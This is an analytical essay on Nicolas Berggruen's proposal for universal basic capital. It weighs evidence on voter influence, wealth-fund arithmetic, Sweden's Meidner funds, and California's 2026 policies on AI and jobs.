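The best-known evidence for such a bleak view is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Gilens and Page used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with median incomes and people at the 90th income percentile. They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether it happened within four years.

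When Gilens and Page considered each group separately, the wishes of average citizens predicted policy quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64, compared with 0.81 for the affluent. When they put both groups and the interest groups into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, while it was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for the interest groups. A change that one in five affluent people supported had an 18% chance of happening, and one that four in five supported had a 45% chance. The chance stayed at around 30% however many average citizens supported the change. On this account, average citizens often get what they want, but only because richer people want it too.

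Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that much of this line of research rests on a statistical illusion. He mainly criticizes the method in Gilens's earlier work, which kept only the questions on which two income groups differed by more than ten points. The poor (at the 10th percentile) and the affluent differed by that much on 723 questions.

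The problem, known as Simpson's paradox, comes from combining two sets of policies: those the affluent liked more than the poor did, and those the poor liked more. The first set passed more often but tended to have less support among the poor. Within each set, policies with more support from the poor were more likely to pass. Combining the sets hides this pattern, because the policies that passed despite low support from the poor cancel out those that failed despite high support, so the poor appear to have no influence.

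To test the explanation, Enns generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which both groups had the same influence, 0.164. Gilens's method produced estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 it produces with the real data. When Enns adjusted for the difference between the two sets of policies, the estimates from the real data became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

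The 2014 study used all the questions and a different method, so this result does not directly refute it. Enns argues that other common methods can also mislead. The views of middle-income and affluent people correlate at 0.94 in the raw data, which makes it nearly impossible to tell whose views politicians were following. When he treated the public as a single group, policy did reflect its wishes, even after allowing for interest groups.

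Even after the correction, policies are more likely to pass when the affluent like them more than other people do. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this with Enns in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- …"?* (2026) and asked whether the usual conclusion was really so wrong. Enns replied that politicians have no figures on these differences in opinion and would look for broad support instead, so something else must explain the pattern, though he did not know what.

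Both men agree that these surveys provide no information about the very rich. The "affluent" household in the data had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, and Enns compares it to a family of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The data include no one comparable to the owner of a social network. Berggruen may therefore be right that ten people can have more power than 100 million, but the evidence does not support his stronger claim that voters have almost no power.

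### What states and voters had done by 2026

The surveys also end in 2002, and AI has since become a new issue for voters and legislators to act on. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has gone further and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

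Democracies no longer leave technology companies alone, though the new laws come mainly from US states. These laws are modest and mainly require companies to describe what they are doing. In New York, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine would be less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue.

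On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and the industry lost nearly all of them. This is the pressure from below that Scheer had missed in the book. But most opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and pollution, and a town that refuses a data centre has no say over the model a company trains somewhere else.

### The pandemic as a rehearsal

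Berggruen argued that no town or state can govern a technology that crosses borders, and gave COVID-19 as an example. He said that technology and capital markets had responded quickly while culture and governance "fell down". He added that countries had not cooperated or shared information and technology, and blamed this for making the crisis much worse and more uneven.

The figures support what he said about vaccines. A week before the episode came out, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, told its annual assembly that ten countries had administered more than 75% of all doses. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, had shipped 72 million doses to 125 countries and territories, enough for barely 1% of their people. It had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022.

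He was too harsh about information sharing. Scientists in China and Australia published the virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine developers around the world started work from it within days. Sharing a genome didn't leave other countries worse off, but a government that gave away scarce vaccine doses had to justify that to its own unvaccinated citizens. If AI follows the same pattern, governments will warn each other about accidents long before they agree to give up an advantage.

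In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" without saying what these would be. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put that into a written statement.

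## Universal basic capital: how it would work and what it would give people

Berggruen had a plan for sharing the money powerful AI makes, though not for governing it. Perry said powerful technologies would let very few people accumulate vast wealth, and asked how the rest of humanity could get a share. Berggruen agreed that wealth would concentrate, because companies built on technology and intellectual property need fewer people and less capital. He wanted to spread ownership at the start, before anyone gets rich.

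In the Future of Life Institute transcript, Berggruen asks Lucas Perry to imagine starting a company. Perry would keep 80% of it and the other 20% would go to a fund for everyone, with a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) recording each person's share. If the company did well, everyone would gain. People could draw on their accounts to pay for education, health or housing, or to start a business.

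An outline on Berggruen's website, also called *Universal Basic Capital*, adds that sovereign wealth funds would pool the shares but credit them to individuals, who could borrow against their shares' current and potential future value. More money would come from savings and taxes, including relatively high estate taxes. Berggruen would also use the funds to help pay for public education, health, housing and roads, but returns spent on these would not be available to grow in individuals' accounts.

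### Capital or cash

Berggruen called universal basic income "a handout to even things out". Someone who gets a cheque has no stake in the companies that are growing, so they miss out on the compounding growth that owners share. In *Universal Basic Capital*, an essay for the second volume of the Digitalist Papers, Berggruen and Gardels also object that a basic income leaves people without the purpose that work provides and breeds resentment between givers and takers.

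The point about purpose applies just as much to capital, because living on dividends doesn't give people a purpose either. The point about resentment is stronger, but it depends on how people see the payment. Berggruen and Gardels count Alaska's regular payments to residents from oil money as a model for their idea, but residents can hardly tell this dividend from a small basic income.

Berggruen told Perry that universal basic capital does not exclude a basic income. People "still need cash to live", he said, and those without capital may need a basic income to get through. Gardels, in *The Answer to Rising Inequality Isn’t Redistribution*, likewise objects only to relying "mostly" on transfers.

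### Why returns matter more than wages

Berggruen and Gardels base their case on the economist Thomas Piketty's formula r > g. If the return on capital (r) is higher than the growth rate of the economy (g), people who own things get richer faster than people who work. They cite an estimate that American productivity has grown 86% since 1979 and hourly pay only 27%, and another that the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares. They expect AI to widen the gap by moving more of the value from workers to whoever owns the machines.

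The formula also depends on owners reinvesting enough of their returns. Suppose capital earns 5% a year and wages grow by 2%. After thirty years, owners who reinvest everything have 4.3 times their starting capital, while wages have grown to 1.8 times their starting level. But owners who spend three of those five percentage points only keep pace with wages. A billionaire can live on a small fraction of the returns, while a family that uses its account for rent or tuition cannot leave much to compound, so shares that were equal at the start would not stay equal for long.

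The labour economist David Autor offers a different remedy. He argues that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting more workers do jobs that now require rare expertise. Berggruen and Gardels reply in their essay that owners would still pull ahead even if he is right. That may be true, but it understates the value of his approach. They quote James Manyika of Google saying that labour income "remains the most important for the majority", so a policy that raised pay would help most people within a few years, whereas a fund takes decades to grow.

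### The models

Norway's $1.8 trillion oil fund is the largest example in the essay. It is worth about $320,000 per Norwegian, an amount few countries could match without similar oil wealth. Berggruen and Gardels write that the fund pays out benefits to citizens. It does this by helping to fund public services, not through individual accounts that Norwegians can draw on.

Berggruen and Gardels consider Australia perhaps the best example. Since 1992, employers there have had to pay into retirement accounts for their staff, and the savings now exceed the country's annual output. But people receive these contributions only while they have a job, and Berggruen and Gardels expect AI to take jobs away. They acknowledge that a fund for the whole public needs a different design.

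Accounts for children avoid that problem. Britain's Child Trust Fund opened 6.3 million accounts before David Cameron's government ended it in 2011. By April 2023 the accounts held £9 billion, or about £1,400 each, of which the government had put in £2 billion in total. Berggruen and Gardels call the fund a clear success in encouraging saving, but the £9 billion includes both families' own payments and market growth, so it isn't a measure of how much extra anyone saved.

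They wrongly describe the American version, Trump Accounts, as a $1,000 account opened automatically for every citizen under eight. According to the IRS's *Trump Accounts* page, the government pays the $1,000 only for citizens born from 2025 to 2028, and a parent has to request it even if the Treasury has already opened the account. The accounts themselves are open to any child under 18 with a Social Security number, according to Investor.gov's *Trump Accounts*, which gives 1 October 2026 as the end of automatic enrolment. A ten-year-old therefore has an account with nothing in it unless somebody pays in. If a baby does get the $1,000, it would grow to about $2,400 by age 18 at a 5% return.

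### A tax on data

Berggruen and Gardels recognise that savings schemes mostly help people who can already save. They cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 saved, and conclude that the government must supply the first deposit. California looked at one way to raise the money, a "data dividend" that Governor Gavin Newsom suggested in 2019. He then asked the Berggruen Institute to work out the details, and the institute hired the Blue Sky Consulting Group.

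The consultants designed a "data dependence tax" on companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. It would take 1% of what they earn in California from running platforms such as eBay or Uber, from targeted advertising and from selling personal data. Based on 2021 figures, this would raise $434 million a year.

California has about 31 million adults, so that is $14 each. If the state invested $14 a year for every adult at a 5% return, each would have about $930 after thirty years. To pay every adult $1,000 a year immediately, the tax rate would have to be 71% instead of 1%. Berggruen and Gardels say the tax would raise much more today, and they would extend it to AI models trained on people's data. But they warn that companies might leave a state that acted alone.

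This is also an ordinary tax, and the proceeds go into a fund. The consultants considered letting companies hand over shares instead but did not model it. That option is much closer to Lucas and his 20%.

### What a stake in AI would pay

By 2026 the idea of shared ownership had moved from data to the AI companies themselves. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and press reports have put a possible public stake in the company at 5%. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill for a 50% public stake in large AI companies. Berggruen had argued for shared ownership years earlier, but this does not show that either proposal came from him.

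Investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion in the spring of 2026. The table divides several stakes among 340 million Americans, based on an assumed yearly return of 4% and an assumed value of roughly $70 trillion for all companies listed in the United States.

| Who owns what | Capital per person | Income per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Public owns 5% of OpenAI | $125 | $5 |
| Public owns 50% of OpenAI | $1,250 | $50 |
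| Public owns 20% of all listed US companies | $41,000 | $1,650 |
| Capital needed to pay $1,000 a month | $300,000 | $12,000 |

A higher valuation would barely change the first row, since every extra $100 billion adds only $15 to each person's capital. The third row is the fairest test of Berggruen's idea, because he wanted people to have a piece of everything. An extra $1,650 a year would matter to a poor family, but nobody could live on it. It would also take decades to reach, because his 20% comes from new companies and the big ones already have owners. The last row adds up to about $100 trillion, more than all the listed companies are worth. Universal basic capital could replace wages only if AI made capital far more valuable than it is now, so for a long time people would have to rely mainly on the cash that Berggruen treats as a stopgap.

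### Is it really not redistribution?

Berggruen told Perry that redistribution through taxes is "toxic" because it moves money from the haves to the have-nots and leaves the divide in place. The Berggruen Institute's *Universal Capital* page defines the alternative, pre-distribution, as sharing wealth broadly "as it is being produced".

Suppose Lucas's company makes $10 million and pays all of it out. If the fund owns 20% of the company, it gets $2 million and Lucas gets $8 million. A 20% tax on profits would split the money the same way, with the government getting the $2 million. The federal tax on corporate profits is already 21%, so in terms of profits, the American public has long had the equivalent of a one-fifth stake in every profitable company.

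The stake raises more than a profits tax if the company loses money for years and then sells for $1 billion. The tax collects nothing from the company in that time, while the fund's shares are worth $200 million at the sale. Lucas would also find it harder to escape a shareholder than a tax office by moving abroad. These are good reasons to prefer shares, but the founder still bears a cost.

Berggruen said the 20% "won't make a difference" to Lucas, who will be successful either way. This may be true of a founder who would have started the company for half the reward, but it isn't true of investors. If they put $90 million into a company they expect to be worth $100 million, they expect to gain $10 million. If a fund that paid nothing takes a fifth of the company, they expect to lose $10 million instead, so they won't invest. Berggruen expected companies to need less capital, which would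 make this a small problem, but leading AI companies have needed tens of billions of dollars.

Timing also matters. Lucas gives away part of a company that is worth nothing yet, so the idea that nobody loses has some merit. A free stake in OpenAI would be redistribution, because it would come from the current shareholders.

Sweden had this argument after 1975, when Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the trade union confederation LO, proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits every year to funds controlled by employees. The companies would pay no cash, but the funds' holdings would keep growing. If a company's yearly profit were 10% of its value, the funds would receive shares worth 2% of the company each year and own half of it after about 35 years.

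Business owners understood that they would eventually lose control, and in October 1983 tens of thousands of people marched against the plan in Stockholm. The Social Democrats passed a much weaker version that December, which used taxes to buy shares and limited how much of a company each fund could own. A centre-right government abolished the funds after winning the 1991 election. Berggruen's 20% is a single transfer, so it would never give the public control and should frighten owners less than Meidner's plan did.

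### When share prices fall

Owners also risk losing money when the stock market falls. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026. A family that had borrowed against its account to buy a home might have had to sell its shares while prices were down. A basic income doesn't shrink when the market falls, though a legislature can cut it.

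One argument for still holding AI shares is that they insure workers against losing their jobs to AI. If AI takes people's jobs and makes its owners rich, the shares pay out when workers most need the money, and if AI disappoints, the shares fall but the jobs remain. This insurance would fail if AI replaced workers while competition kept profits low. It could also fail in the scenarios modelled in ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, where weakening demand eventually lowers returns to capital. A fund that owns the whole market is less exposed to a slump in AI, though it also pays less if AI companies take most of the gains.

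A government that depends on share prices may also go easier on the companies. Walters (2026), in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, describes politicians who want to get tougher on AI while relying on the proceeds of AI stocks for the state budget. A public fund that held many AI shares would give every voter a smaller version of the same conflict of interest.

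### Would shares give people power?

Perry's main objection was that people would lose power. Workers have some say today because employers need them. If machines take over the work, people lose that say along with their wages and come to depend on payments. Perry doubted that their votes alone would then give them power over their lives and over how others use the technology.

Berggruen replied that capital is more dignified than a handout and that more free time is good news, though he called what people will do with it "a real question". He mostly agreed with Perry about power because he thought voters had little real influence. The evidence for that claim is mixed. If he is right about voters, people's power would have to come from the shares themselves.

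*Controlling the capital after AGI*, by Trammell and Ho (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI, offers a way to check whether they could. It ranks schemes for sharing wealth by how much control over capital they give citizens. Charity from the rich gives none. With a basic income, citizens control capital only through the politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder on citizens' behalf and collects dividends wherever a company moves. Universal basic capital lets people vote and collect dividends themselves.

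At the far end of the ranking, each citizen would own actual machines with a kill switch. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous, but it illustrates their reasoning. They suggest that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because workers had become valuable and could organise strikes, since they lived together in cities and could read. People whose labour is worth nothing cannot strike, and switching off a machine would be the nearest equivalent.

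By this measure Berggruen's scheme is only slightly better than a basic income, because Lucas has 80% of the votes and can always outvote everyone else. Trammell and Ho note that shares may carry no votes, and that a state fund voting as one large shareholder could give citizens more control than millions of separate accounts. Minority owners might also get a veto over certain decisions, which Berggruen could have added to his example without reducing Lucas's profits much.

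Trammell and Ho also argue against their own worry. Nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labour has little market value, including disabled people and above all the elderly. They see no law of nature that would stop this support from continuing indefinitely. This is a serious point, but the comparison is too optimistic. Most pensioners used to work, most workers hope to become pensioners, and workers' taxes pay for much of the system. None of that would be true if hardly anyone had a job.

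Owning shares also depends on the state continuing to protect them. Swedish voters ended the employee funds at an election, and a government that could stop a basic income could also seize people's shares. Small shareholders would at least have powerful allies, because rich people rely on property law too.

Trammell and Ho's best reason for giving people shares instead of cash also conflicts with Berggruen's accounts. People with a basic income could buy shares if they wanted them, but someone who sells shares to pay a debt helps to concentrate ownership, which harms everyone else too. To prevent that, the state would have to restrict sales. Berggruen, however, wants people to use their capital for housing and education, and letting them spend it freely would leave them with less power.

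Berggruen acknowledged that shared ownership would not remove the power of an AI's builder. If Lucas built the most powerful AI in the world, he said, everyone could share the profits, but Lucas would still design the system and choose its limits, "or lack of constraints".

### California's order

On 21 May 2026 Newsom signed an order on AI and jobs. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), promises the state will explore "universal basic capital concepts". The order, *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), does not contain those words. In it, Newsom asks for a review of support for workers who lose their jobs, including severance and "stock or other forms of equity", and tells officials to look for ways to expand employee ownership. Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of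 AI Workforce Impacts* (2026) notes that the order does not have the force of law.

Neither idea is universal. A care worker, a student or someone who has been unemployed for years would get nothing from a laid-off programmer's severance shares. With employee ownership, workers could also lose both their jobs and their savings if their company fails.

According to the law firm Duane Morris, the review of severance and equity was due by 17 November. California does not appear to have published the review, though the order only requires the labour agency to send it to the governor. The report Newsom released on 18 November, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is about safety standards and emergency shutdowns.

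Other parts of the work have produced results. In June the state launched a dashboard to track job losses from AI. Its first figures showed no sign of rising unemployment claims in the occupations most exposed to AI, Padilla reported in *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs*. On 30 September Newsom signed a law requiring employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

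Newsom also told agencies to take account of a public consultation on AI, which had more than 2,700 participants, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. Owning a share of the companies was not among these top themes.
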